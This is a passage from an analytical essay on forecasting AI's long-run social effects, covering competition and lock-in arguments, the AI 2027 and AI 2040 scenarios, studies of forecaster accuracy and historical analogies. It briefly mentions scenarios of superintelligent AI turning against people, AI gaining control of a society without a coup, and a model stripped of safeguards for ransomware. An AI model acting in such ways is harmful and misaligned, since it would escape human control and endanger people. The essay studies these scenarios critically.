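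Assadi thinks three things could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but that hardly anyone wants. Several powers could ban them by agreement, if they could enforce it. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each community could safely ignore its rivals. If nothing else would work, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that all three are missing. With an invented probability of 0.7 that each is missing, given that the ones before it are, this is 0.7³, or about 0.34. With 0.37 for each, it is about 0.05. The lower figure is hard to defend, though, because each failure probably makes the others more likely. For example, powers that can't agree on a treaty are unlikely to agree on a government.

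This reasoning can predict the next few decades only if competition is strong enough that those who opt out fall behind, and often it isn't. Assadi himself gives the example of nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels even though it is generally safer and could make their economies more competitive. He replies that the present may be exceptional. People are far richer than they need to be to survive, which leaves room for choices that make them less competitive, and technology changes so quickly that no institution has time to win out before conditions change again. He expects selection to become stronger once growth and invention slow down.

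This may let the argument hold over centuries, but it weakens the argument for forecasts up to 2056, because rapid AI progress is the kind of change he thinks keeps selection weak. Japan's experience with firearms is consistent with both sides, since the country did without them for two centuries and then no longer could. A forecaster also has to know in advance which practices will be advantageous, because otherwise "what wins will spread" is true of any outcome.

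Suppose the European Union required a human decision on every dismissal and every refused loan, and kept that rule for twenty years without losing trade, people or military strength to countries without it. This would count against the argument, because the competitive pressure to hand decisions to AI would then be weaker than the argument requires.

### Making values last

Assadi also sees AI as a possible escape from competition. Values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them, and partly because information gets lost when someone writes it down. AI systems that could do nearly all human work need not age. Their owners could copy them and restore an earlier version if a system's goals drifted. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that such systems could enable what is usually called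 lock-in, in which an institution pursues the same goals for millions of years, provided it could also defend itself.

The storage part of the argument is strong. Suppose each copy of a binary digit has a 1% chance of flipping in a year. If someone keeps three copies and corrects them every year by majority vote, the chance that the wrong value wins is about 3 × 0.01², or 0.0003. With five copies, it is about 10 × 0.01³, or one in 100,000. Adding copies takes few resources, and each added pair makes errors far rarer, as long as the copies fail independently.

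The meaning of a text can change even when its words do not. The American constitution's guarantee of equal protection has had the same wording since 1868, but courts today read it to require things that few people had in mind then. A defender of lock-in can answer that AI would preserve the interpreter along with the text. Officials two hundred years from now could put a new case to the same system that the founders had consulted.

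That deals with the technical difficulty, but a prediction also needs the political premise that somebody will gain lasting control and want to prevent further change. Finnveden and his co-authors argued mainly that lock-in would be feasible, which is a much weaker claim than that it will happen. Lock-in also conflicts with the argument from competition, since an order that nobody can challenge no longer faces competition. But Assadi points out that competition might change what people value first, so that whoever later gained the power to fix values in place would fix the altered ones.

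Nobody could confirm by 2056 that an institution will last for a million years, but evidence against lock-in could appear much sooner. Lasting control would look harder to achieve if governments that relied on AI for policing and administration fell about as often as other governments. It would also look harder if developers trained each generation of AI systems on the same written principles and the systems' behaviour still kept drifting.

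### Slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI is a normal technology, and they disagree with the idea that it will behave like a separate species. Their use of "normal" covers technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They mean the phrase as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it.

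The prediction relies on a theory of how inventions spread. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan describes four stages for language models: the models themselves, products such as code editors with AI built in, early users who make simple apps with those products, and wider adaptation. Narayanan stresses the gap between models and products, because a test of a model does not show whether a product based on it is useful.

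Electricity shows why the later stages can be slow. At first, factory owners simply replaced the steam engine with an electric motor, and gained little. The large gains came decades later, when they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and could place each machine where the work needed it. If AI follows this pattern, how quickly people reorganise their work will matter more than how quickly models improve.

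Electric motors could not redesign the factories that used them, but AI may be able to do some of the reorganising. New firms can also start with AI and have nothing to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor's supporters can point to surveys of firms, which have so far found shallow use and small effects. These surveys don't settle how fast the change will be, because a fast transformation would also have small effects at first.

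*AI is not normal technology*, a rebuttal written a year after the essay, opens by suggesting that the essay remains popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may well be so, but people's reasons for liking the essay don't affect whether its prediction is right.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people. They found this strange, and asked how reliable people's evidence could have been if one product update changed their minds about where AI was going. They also wrote that two opposing worldviews can each look like a tautology to the people who hold them, which is a problem for anyone who wants to test Narayanan and Kapoor's view. A few months before GPT-5 came out, they had argued that no particular level of ability will set off sudden effects,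 so they would not expect a single breakthrough to prove them wrong either.

The prediction that AI will spread slowly can still be tested. American output per hour of work has grown by about 2% a year on average since the Second World War. If AI raised that growth above 5% a year for five years, the prediction would have failed.

However, this prediction is about the speed of change and gives little indication of its direction. If AI took forty years to spread through the economy, there would still be plenty of time for gradual disempowerment. The main disagreement between the two views is whether institutions will adapt in people's favour as AI spreads. The history of electricity provides limited evidence on this, because electric factories still needed workers.

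### A scenario with grades

A scenario can also serve as an argument, because it has to set out each step and readers can judge whether that step follows from the one before. The best-known example for AI is AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, as AI takes over more and more of AI research. In one ending, superintelligent AI works against people and kills everyone. In the other, which does not require AI that works against people, a few people gain control that nobody can reverse.

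*AI 2027* describes its scenario as a best guess and admits to great uncertainty. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus stresses the "a" in its sentence "We wrote a scenario", since it is only one of the possible scenarios. Readers easily forget this. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then break off relations. The second group's estimate was about three times as high, although a break in relations after an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason.

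The invasion raised the estimate because it supplied a cause. People seem to judge a story partly by how easily they can picture it and how coherent it is, and added detail often improves both. Someone who reads fifty pages about OpenBrain sees a reason for every event but reads nothing about the thousands of other ways events could go.

The AI Futures Project has tried to make up for this by grading its own predictions in *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) expresses the result as a pace, where 100% means that events arrive on schedule. It puts the pace for the numerical predictions at about 65%. A simple average over all 15 predictions would have given 75%, but seven of them concerned computing power, so the group averaged by category.

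Results for individual items varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the best score reached 74.5% by mid-2025, up from 72% but below the forecast of 85%. The length of coding task that AI could complete grew at 66% of the pace on a graph the group had published, but that graph contained an error. The growth was 104% of the pace in a typical run of the group's model that matched the scenario.

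The group graded itself again in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and put the pace at 70–90%. The two grades are hard to compare because the second leaves out the old benchmark predictions, on which progress had been surprisingly slow, and some predictions about computing power, which had mostly been on schedule.

Two of the misses in August concern governments and the public. In the scenario, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, but the group has seen no sign that it did. The group's biggest error was about how much AI matters to the public. The survey it chose to measure this showed no increase, though the group suspects the survey was a poor choice. Predictions about what models can do and what customers will pay have gone better, but that record may not carry over to politics and public opinion, which matter more for the long-run effects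 on society. The group also graded its own predictions.

A scenario is hard to refute when its errors are described as differences in pace, because its authors can push the dates back whenever events come late. In AI 2027, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. The group calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They ask whether reality is "veering off in a different direction entirely", but give no rule for deciding when it has. Their forecasts now also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they would no longer apply if a government slowed it down.

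### A forecast that is also a wish

The same group, the AI Futures Project, published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026 and presents it as a recommendation. The United States and China agree to slow down AI development and check on each other, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the change would then take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year". *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a sympathetic essay, describes the scenario as a wish list.

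Even in the hopeful future described in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, compared with nearly half today. If institutions serve people because they need them, they would have much less reason to do so in the recommended future, although the plan also calls for spreading the technology's power widely.

The group had paid a researcher to criticise drafts, and he published his remaining objections when the scenario came out. He called it an optimistic forecast, something between a prediction and a recommendation, and thought readers could not tell which parts the authors wanted and which they had included for realism. In the scenario, for example, people hand control of the world to AI in 2040, and it isn't clear whether the authors consider this the best outcome or only the best achievable one. He would have removed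 every date after the treaty.

He also expected AI to cause enough political trouble inside America and China to make their leaders cautious. He thought that the scenario treated an arms race between the two countries as the default, and that this could help bring one about. Merton's point about public predictions applies here with more force than it does to most forecasts, because millions of people have read the scenario.

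His last objection was that AI has changed the world much less than its abilities would suggest. He argued that someone who had seen today's AI test scores ten or twenty years ago would have imagined a transformed world, perhaps one in which AI had destroyed most office jobs. He wanted anyone who predicts sudden change to explain why the next decade would be different. An AI 2027 co-author replied that AI companies' revenue had grown faster than the scenario predicted, and that using AI to speed up AI research was an important real-world effect. The reply is reasonable, but faster research inside a few companies does not yet amount to a changed society.

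### Several futures at once

*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out five scenarios rather than a single forecast. They differ mainly in whether AI research speeds itself up or levels off, and in whether one actor or many control the most advanced systems. Each scenario has two endings.

In the Plateau scenario, developers run out of good training data, investors lose interest, and progress largely stalls by late 2026. That part already looks wrong, since the AI Futures Project's August update still had a leading index of AI capabilities rising by 15 points a year. Plateau's assumption that businesses would take years to fit AI into complicated work has held up better so far.

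CFG also concludes that futures without major disruption are unlikely. Its scenarios can't support this conclusion, because CFG picked the ten endings partly for being varied and thought-provoking. The number of disruptive endings is therefore not evidence of how likely disruption is. Agreement between different sets of scenarios is also weaker evidence than it seems, because CFG consulted the people behind AI 2027 and other scenario projects, and met regularly with other groups to criticise one another's drafts.

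Scenarios are better suited to testing plans. In Plateau's first ending, "A bright winter", AI settles into ordinary life as a useful tool. In the second, "Decentralised mayhem", a research group strips the safeguards from a freely available model, and criminals use the resulting uncensored versions to launch a wave of ransomware against shops, delivery networks and local governments. The assumption of non-adversarial AI still holds because the model does what the criminals ask. A town council could use these endings to consider whether to keep a few clerks who can work without computers. The clerks would keep its offices open during a ransomware attack, but in the first ending the council would pay their salaries without needing that protection. This comparison is useful even if neither ending is likely, but the council still needs a probability to decide how many clerks to keep.

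## How accurate past forecasts of social and technological change have been

The council could ask a forecaster for that probability, but it would want to know how often forecasters have been right about such things. Most measurements of forecasters' accuracy cover short periods. The Good Judgment Project was a forecasting tournament that the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues ran in the 2010s with money from an American intelligence research agency. Most of its questions closed within six months. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), a review that Luke Muehlhauser wrote for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, includes the project's results by how far ahead the forecasts were made. About a year before a question closed, ordinary participants leaned towards the right answer about as often as they would have by chance. Superforecasters, people with a proven record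 of high accuracy in scored tournaments, did substantially better and were roughly as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead.

The political experts in Tetlock's earlier study, published in 2005, were not very accurate when forecasting one or two years ahead, and were only slightly worse over longer periods. Many people cite the study as evidence that expert forecasts fall to the level of chance after about five years, but Muehlhauser looked up the scores and found a smaller decline than he had expected. For forecasts of one or two years, the experts' stated probabilities typically differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points, and they predicted about 16% of the variation in outcomes. For longer forecasts, mostly of three to five years, the gap was about 16 points and the share of variation they predicted was about 13%.

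### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

As part of the same project, Tetlock asked a few questions with much longer time horizons in 1988 and 1997. The last forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated how likely it was that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years, with at least one test explosion as proof. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes, such as a secession from Sudan or a shift in the border between Russia and Ukraine. Fifteen people counted as specialists on nuclear weapons and nine on borders because they had worked or written on the topic.

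The table gives their Brier scores, where lower is better. The base-rate column shows the score of an imaginary forecaster who gives every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases that changed. Nobody could have known that share beforehand, so this forecaster is harder to beat than one who had to estimate it.

| Topic and period | Cases that changed | Base-rate forecast | Non-specialists | Specialists |
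|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over 25 years, the nuclear specialists had about half the error of the base-rate forecaster. They gave an average probability of 0.72 to the changes that happened and 0.09 to those that did not, compared with 0.52 and 0.13 for the non-specialists. When specialists put the chance of a change above 50%, it did not happen in 23% of cases, compared with 45% for the non-specialists. One participant wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons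 the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

On borders, specialists did no better than non-specialists, and by 25 years both groups were only about an eighth better than the base rate. Their error grew by about 0.005 a year, two and a half times as fast as error on nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues extended these curves and calculated that border forecasts would be no better than answering 0.5 to everything, which gives an error score of 0.25, soon after 50 years. The nuclear specialists would still beat that score after 100 years. This is a low standard for rare events, since predicting no border changes at all over 25 years would have scored 0.23. The border forecasts would probably stop being useful well before their error reached 0.25.

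Long forecasts also require people to work out how a risk adds up over time. If the chance of an event is 10% in every five-year period, the chance that it happens within 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. When participants gave 10% or more for the first five years, their figures for the later periods were usually lower than this calculation implies. The nuclear specialists came closest. Most participants seem to have stayed too close to their first number, although a forecaster may have good reasons to expect a risk to shrink over time.

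This is the best evidence that anyone can forecast politics 25 years ahead, but it is thin. All the nuclear changes came from three countries. Participants spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 0.1, so 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and his co-authors chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and describe the exercise as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

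People who dismiss a catastrophe can also look more accurate than they are if the forecast period happens to be calm. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat within ten years at 5% on average, while the others put it at 13%. The specialists scored better because nobody used them, but they would have scored worse if someone had.

The gap between the two subjects may exist because a country that wants a bomb has to enrich uranium or produce plutonium, and the physics is the same everywhere, whereas no comparable science explains when a province will secede. Many long-run effects of AI, such as a change in who holds political power, seem more like secession than uranium enrichment. On such questions, a specialist's 25-year forecast may deserve no more trust than any other well-informed person's.

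### A year of social trends

Psychologists and sociologists study much of what AI might change, such as what people believe and how content they are. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports two tournaments that tested how well such researchers could predict these changes. In May 2020, 86 teams made 359 forecasts. Each forecast gave monthly values over the next year for one of 12 American measures, including life satisfaction, political polarisation, support for the two main parties, and racial and gender bias. The teams received 39 months of past data and could use any method. In the second tournament, that November, 120 teams made 546 forecasts for the next six months.

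The organisers compared the forecasts from the first tournament with those of 802 members of the public, who saw the same data. They also compared the forecasts from both tournaments with those of three simple statistical methods: the historical average, a straight-line trend and a random walk, which starts from the latest value and adds changes like those seen in the past.

Overall, the social scientists did no better than the public. They were more accurate on four of the 12 measures, and the evidence of a difference was strong only for life satisfaction. They beat all three simple statistical methods on one measure in the first tournament and on five in the second. For polarisation in the second tournament, the straight-line forecast had about half the scientists' error.

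Forecasts for later months were sometimes more accurate than forecasts for earlier ones. The organisers divided each forecast's average error by the measure's typical month-to-month change in the past, so a result of 1 means the forecast missed by one ordinary month's change. In the first tournament, the average was 3.16 for the first six months and 2.59 for the last six. Many teams had assumed that the coming months would resemble the last few. The pandemic then pushed several measures away from their usual levels, and by winter they were drifting back. When teams forecast that winter again in November, with six more months of data, their average error fell from 2.54 to 1.99.

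The more accurate teams used past data rather than theory or intuition alone, and preferred simple statistical models to complicated ones. They were also more likely to have members who had published on the topic, had taken part in earlier tournaments or came from different disciplines. A team's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. The effects were small. The two largest, choosing a simpler model and having tournament experience, each accounted for only about 1% of the variation in accuracy. Teams that revised their forecasts in November did no better than teams that had just joined.

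The Forecasting Collaborative accepts that social scientists might forecast better in normal times than in a pandemic. But it picked these measures partly because existing theories were supposed to explain how disease and isolation would affect them, so those theories should have helped. A period of widespread AI use would hardly be normal either. A more serious limitation is that the forecasts covered monthly changes over one year, which are very different from slow changes over thirty years. Extending the past trend in a straight line might give the most accurate forecast over twelve months and still miss the decade in which the trend changes direction.

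Poor measurement may explain some of the poor results, but it cannot explain the whole pattern. Life satisfaction, for instance, was estimated by a program from Twitter messages. But party support, which was measured by good national polls, was among the hardest to forecast, while gender bias, which was measured using volunteers on a website, was among the easiest. Measures that had varied more in the past tended to be harder to forecast.

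### Individual lives

The social scientists may have had too little information, with only 39 monthly figures to work from. In 2020, the sociologist Matthew Salganik and more than a hundred co-authors reported on a contest that gave forecasters far more. It drew on a study that had followed several thousand American families from a child's birth and had collected nearly 13,000 pieces of information on each family by the time the child was nine. Teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's perseverance, the family's material hardship, whether the family was evicted, whether the main carer lost a job, and whether the carer took job training. The organisers held back the true answers for some families and used them to score 160 teams.

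They measured how much each team reduced the squared error compared with predicting the average for everyone. The best entries reduced it by about 20% for grades and hardship, and by about 5% for the other four outcomes. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes*, 21% of carers in the data that teams could see had lost a job. Predicting that probability for everyone gives a Brier score of 0.21 × 0.79, or about 0.166. A 5% improvement lowers it only to about 0.158.

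A simple model with four facts about each family did almost as well as the best entries, some of which used complex machine learning. The teams tended to make errors on the same families, whatever their methods. This suggests that much of what decided the outcomes was missing from the data, or had not happened yet when the child was nine. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, and concluded that the sources of unpredictability they found may apply broadly.

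Forecasters of society can be more hopeful, because totals are easier to predict than individual cases as long as conditions stay similar. Conditions did stay similar in the contest, since the families whose answers were hidden came from the same cities and years as the rest. Forecasts for 2056 have to rely on data about families who grew up before AI was common, and more data of that kind would help less than one might think.

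### Eight charts from the same songs

Salganik's contest could not show how differently the same lives might have turned out, because each family lives only once. The same is true of societies, but Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts had earlier run an experiment in which the same pop songs could succeed or fail several times. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) describes how they put 48 songs by unknown bands on a website and recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a site for teenagers, to listen to, rate and download them. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The website randomly assigned each of the others to one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in each world.

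Different songs became hits in different worlds. The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among people who could not see others' choices. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", a song that ranked 26th for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another.

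In a second experiment, the website listed songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them over the page. This made popularity more visible, and the results became more unequal and harder to predict. Better market research would not have helped, because the worlds started with the same songs and similar listeners. Salganik and colleagues suspect that record companies fail to pick hits for this reason rather than through incompetence.

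In every world, however, downloads were more concentrated on a few songs than they were when people chose independently. A forecaster who understood this could have predicted that there would be a few big hits without knowing which songs they would be. Similarly, it might be possible to foresee that a few AI companies will have most of the customers, even if early luck determines which companies those are.

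The experiment doesn't show that wars or constitutions depend on luck to the same degree, since downloading a free song takes a few seconds and commits nobody to anything. But the only social influence in the experiment was a number on a screen, and Salganik and his co-authors expect advertising and media attention to make social influence much stronger outside the laboratory.

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts later reversed the popularity figures, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular, and then let 12,207 people use the site. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the very best songs eventually regained their popularity. This gives some experimental support to Merton's point about public predictions, at least for songs. A confident published forecast that everyone will soon use a certain AI product might similarly help to bring that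 about, but less so if the product is plainly worse than its rivals.

### Scoring old forecasts about technology

Long-range forecasts from around 1970 can already be scored. Muehlhauser hoped to learn from such forecasts but found most of them unusable. For example, a 1964 report predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. Another prediction from that year was that there would be a central data store with "wide access" by 1991. If wide access means thousands of people, the early internet fulfilled the prediction in time, but if it means billions, the prediction was decades too early.

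Even a precise forecast may be hard to check. One 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. The count depends on where each city's boundaries are drawn, and the available sources had no figures for that exact year. Old forecasts also rarely include probabilities. A forecaster who was right half the time was overconfident if he claimed to be 90% sure, but not if he claimed 50%. Words such as "likely" are too vague to show which he meant. In 1961 the American military chiefs told President Kennedy that a plan to invade Cuba had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against.

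A good score would also be hard to interpret, because old exercises seldom asked ordinary educated people the same questions, which leaves nothing to compare the experts with. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known long-range studies ever went back to check them, so the forecasters probably had little reason to be careful.

Some old forecasts were accurate. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000, and the actual level was about 370. Both quantities build up slowly from a known starting point, and most of the people who would be alive in 2000 had already been born by 1980, so neither forecast required much insight into how people would behave.

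Open Philanthropy also paid for a larger count, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). The engineer Carie Mullins and her colleagues took 769 forecasts of ten years or more from reports by governments, the United Nations, the Club of Rome and others. They could check 435 and used 423 in their statistics. They counted a forecast as successful if the event missed the predicted date by no more than 30% of the forecast's length. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000, for example, succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

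By this rule, every forecasting method did better than uninformed guessing, and forecasts based on trends did better than those based on expert opinion. Economic forecasts were the least accurate. Forecasts of more than 20 years were about as accurate as those of ten, but the rule allows larger errors over longer periods, so a 30-year forecast may miss by nine years in either direction and still count as accurate. Mullins's results therefore suggest that the error in years grows roughly in proportion to the length of the forecast.

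Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the study, warned readers not to draw major conclusions from it. Mullins had treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, which produced some odd verdicts. A 1978 forecast put the share of working-age Canadian women with jobs in 1990 at 55.2%. The actual share was 58.5%, which most people would call close, but the study counted the forecast as a failure because the share had already reached 55% in 1985. The study also included forecasts that something would not happen, such as one that fusion power would still be insignificant in 2000. Comparing these with random guesses about dates makes little sense. The study never reached a verdict on more than 40% of the forecasts that seemed clear enough to check, and these may well have differed from the rest.

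A smaller case supports Mullins's result on trends. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*. The book's list of 100 technology predictions is perhaps its easiest part to evaluate (Open Philanthropy, 2017). In 2002 a panel assembled by Richard Albright judged that fewer than half of the predictions had come true on time, but that about 80% of those in computing and communications had. Albright credited the steady fall in the cost of computing, which gave forecasters in that field a trend to follow.

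AI forecasters have similar trends in computing power and test scores to work from. But Kahn and Wiener's list mostly predicts what engineers would build. Someone who knew in 1967 that people would own computers could not have worked out from that how computers would affect newspapers or elections.

### What people expected of the telephone

In *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool compared what people had predicted about the telephone's social effects, from its invention in 1876 onwards, with what happened. Some predictions were badly wrong. William Preece, an engineer at the British Post Office, told a parliamentary committee in 1879 that Britain had less use for the telephone than America because it had plenty of messenger boys. Others were very accurate. In 1878, when people mostly rented telephones in pairs to connect two fixed places, Alexander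 Graham Bell described to investors a network of wires that would link homes, shops and factories through a central office.

Pool thought that the best forecasters were those who understood both the technology and the market. Bell and his company's managers asked what the network would cost and who would pay for it, while many scientists and journalists asked only what was technically possible. This lesson is plausible and fits Narayanan's emphasis on the gap between AI models and useful products. But Bell's company also built the network he had described, so his forecast was partly a plan, and he had more power than Preece to make it come true. The leaders of AI companies are in the same position today, so their predictions are better evidence of what they will build than of how everyone else will respond.

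Forecasting is also difficult because one technology can have opposing effects. The telephone helped firms put their offices in skyscrapers, because clerks no longer had to carry every message down to the street. But it also helped firms move factories to the outskirts while managers stayed downtown, and helped families live further out. Someone who predicted in 1900 that the telephone would empty the city centre would have anticipated the growth of the suburbs but missed the skyscrapers. Even if a forecast had been correct, it would be hard to tell whether the forecaster had understood the telephone's effects, because lifts, trams and later cars were also changing cities.

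### Cash machines and bank tellers

American banks began installing cash machines around 1970. The machines did much of a teller's work, so it was natural to expect that banks would soon need far fewer tellers. The economist James Bessen found that between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers in an average city branch fell from about 20 to 13, but the number of city branches rose by about 43% because branches had become cheaper to run. Tellers also spent less time counting money and more time selling accounts and loans.

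On these figures, the number of tellers in city branches fell by about 7% (1.43 × 13/20 ≈ 0.93), whereas the machines alone would have cut it by 35%. Across the country, the number of tellers grew from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. The machines were not the only cause of this growth, because states and then Congress also relaxed the laws that had limited where banks could open branches.

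The direct effect of the machines was real and easy to foresee, but the forecast failed because it left out what banks would do with the savings. In general, if a technology cuts the labour needed for each unit of a service by a share s, the amount of the service has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − s) to keep employment the same. A 35% cut therefore requires growth of about 54%. An accountant who wants to know what AI will do to jobs in her profession has to ask both how much of the work AI can do and how much more accounting people would buy if it were cheaper.

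Accounts of bank teller employment are reassuring or gloomy depending on the year in which they end, and they often leave out the later decline. As customers moved to banking on their phones, banks closed branches, and by the early 2020s fewer than 400,000 tellers remained. A forecast from 1980 that the number of tellers would fall was wrong for thirty years but right after forty, mostly because of smartphones, which did not exist when the forecaster wrote.

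### The forecasts that people remember

The examples of bank tellers, messenger boys and Bell's network are also famous because they make good stories. Writers remember predictions that were strikingly right or wrong and forget thousands of dull ones. If 1,000 people each answer ten yes-or-no questions about the next half century by tossing a coin, on average about one of them will get all ten right (1,000/2¹⁰ ≈ 1). Later readers will think foresight is possible if only that person's book stays in print, and impossible if people mainly collect the worst errors. Tetlock and the Forecasting Collaborative avoided this bias by fixing the questions in advance and keeping every answer, but nobody can now do that for nineteenth-century predictions.

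Even a complete archive of past forecasts would favour subjects such as borders, bombs and poll results, which researchers ask about because everyone can agree on what happened. It is much harder to settle whether people have lost influence over their institutions, as Kulveit and colleagues fear they will, and a forecaster's record on bombs may be a poor guide to how well they can forecast this.

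The scored forecasts also concern societies in which people and their organisations made all the decisions. Skill in forecasting them might carry over to societies with AI agents, but none of these studies tested that. New kinds of agents have arrived before, but people at the time seldom made forecasts that could be scored. For example, London merchants founded the East India Company in 1600 with plans for the spice trade, and no forecast survives of how likely it was to govern much of India one day.

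## Analogies with human encounters and corporations

A collection of historical parallels to AI risk, posted online in January 2026, compares the East India Company to software that firms bring in to manage trade, finance or logistics. The Company began as a trader and became a government, acquiring an army and the right to collect taxes along the way. The collection's author thinks AI systems could gain practical control over a society in a similar way, without a coup.

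An argument by analogy with a past case has four steps: the past case had certain features, those features caused a certain outcome, the new case shares the features, and so a similar outcome is likely. The causal claim is usually the hardest to establish, because each historical case happened only once, with all its features present together.

The features that two cases share may not have caused the outcome. Like an AI system, the East India Company had a narrow goal and a role in other people's trade. So did the Levant Company, which London merchants also ran under a royal charter, but it traded with the Ottoman Empire for over two centuries and never governed any of it. The East India Company came to rule much of India partly because Mughal power broke up in the eighteenth century. If a weak state was the real cause, a forecaster should study the strength of a country's institutions rather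 than how narrow an AI system's goals are.

The East India Company's directors had less control over their men in Bengal than a firm would have over a non-adversarial AI system, and this difference may matter more than the resemblance between the cases. The men were months by ship from London, and they conquered territory that the directors had not asked for. A firm can read its software's records the same day, and a non-adversarial system would stop when told to.

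Finally, someone may have chosen a case because of how it ended. History contains so many encounters that anyone could compile a long list of newcomers who took over, whether that happens in half of all cases or one in a hundred. Such a list should therefore hardly change anyone's estimate of how often newcomers take over, but it can show that an outcome is possible and how it might come about.

### Conquest and trade

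The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru are probably the most familiar comparison. The January collection uses them to show that a small group with modest advantages in information and coordination, and more willingness to use violence, can redirect a whole civilisation. But smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520, in the middle of the war, and most of the soldiers who besieged the city the next year came from Indigenous peoples who wanted to end Aztec rule. The collection also mentions that Pizarro reached Peru during a civil war and after disease had weakened the population. With these other factors involved, it is hard to say how much the Spaniards' planning contributed.

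These cases are also poor analogies for non-adversarial AI. Cortés and Pizarro each took an emperor hostage and used force. Without the deception and violence, very little of the conquest is left to learn from.

Encounters based on trade are more useful analogies. Before Britain claimed New Zealand in 1840, European traders sold muskets to Māori. Tribes in the north got them first and raided their neighbours, who then had to put their labour into preparing flax to buy muskets of their own. The wars killed perhaps 20,000 people. The traders supplied what their customers asked for, and the harm came from upsetting the balance of power between tribes. Obedient AI could similarly upset the balance between firms or countries. Muskets are weapons, though, and most AI does office work, so the comparison is a better guide to military uses of AI. The fighting also died down once most tribes had muskets,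 which suggests that the dangerous period may be when only some groups have the new technology.

### Corporations as artificial agents

Corporations are a better analogy than conquerors for AI that does not work against people, since most of them obey the law most of the time and have still changed society. *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (Kuipers, 2012) describes corporations as artificial agents that people already live with. The law creates a corporation, which can then own property, sign contracts, sue and stand trial. It has goals, makes plans and uses its resources to carry them out. A large corporation is also a different agent from any of the people in it. Apple, for example, was able to get rid of its co-founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985.

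Kuipers thinks corporations have several advantages over people. They have no fixed lifespan, so their wealth can keep compounding. At 5% a year, money grows about sevenfold in 40 years, roughly one working life, and about 1,500-fold in 150 years. People can easily create, split and merge corporations, which helps owners hide who is responsible for what. Competition favours corporations that protect their wealth, and they use some of that wealth to influence voters and laws. In 2010, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United* that corporations could spend freely on political messages.

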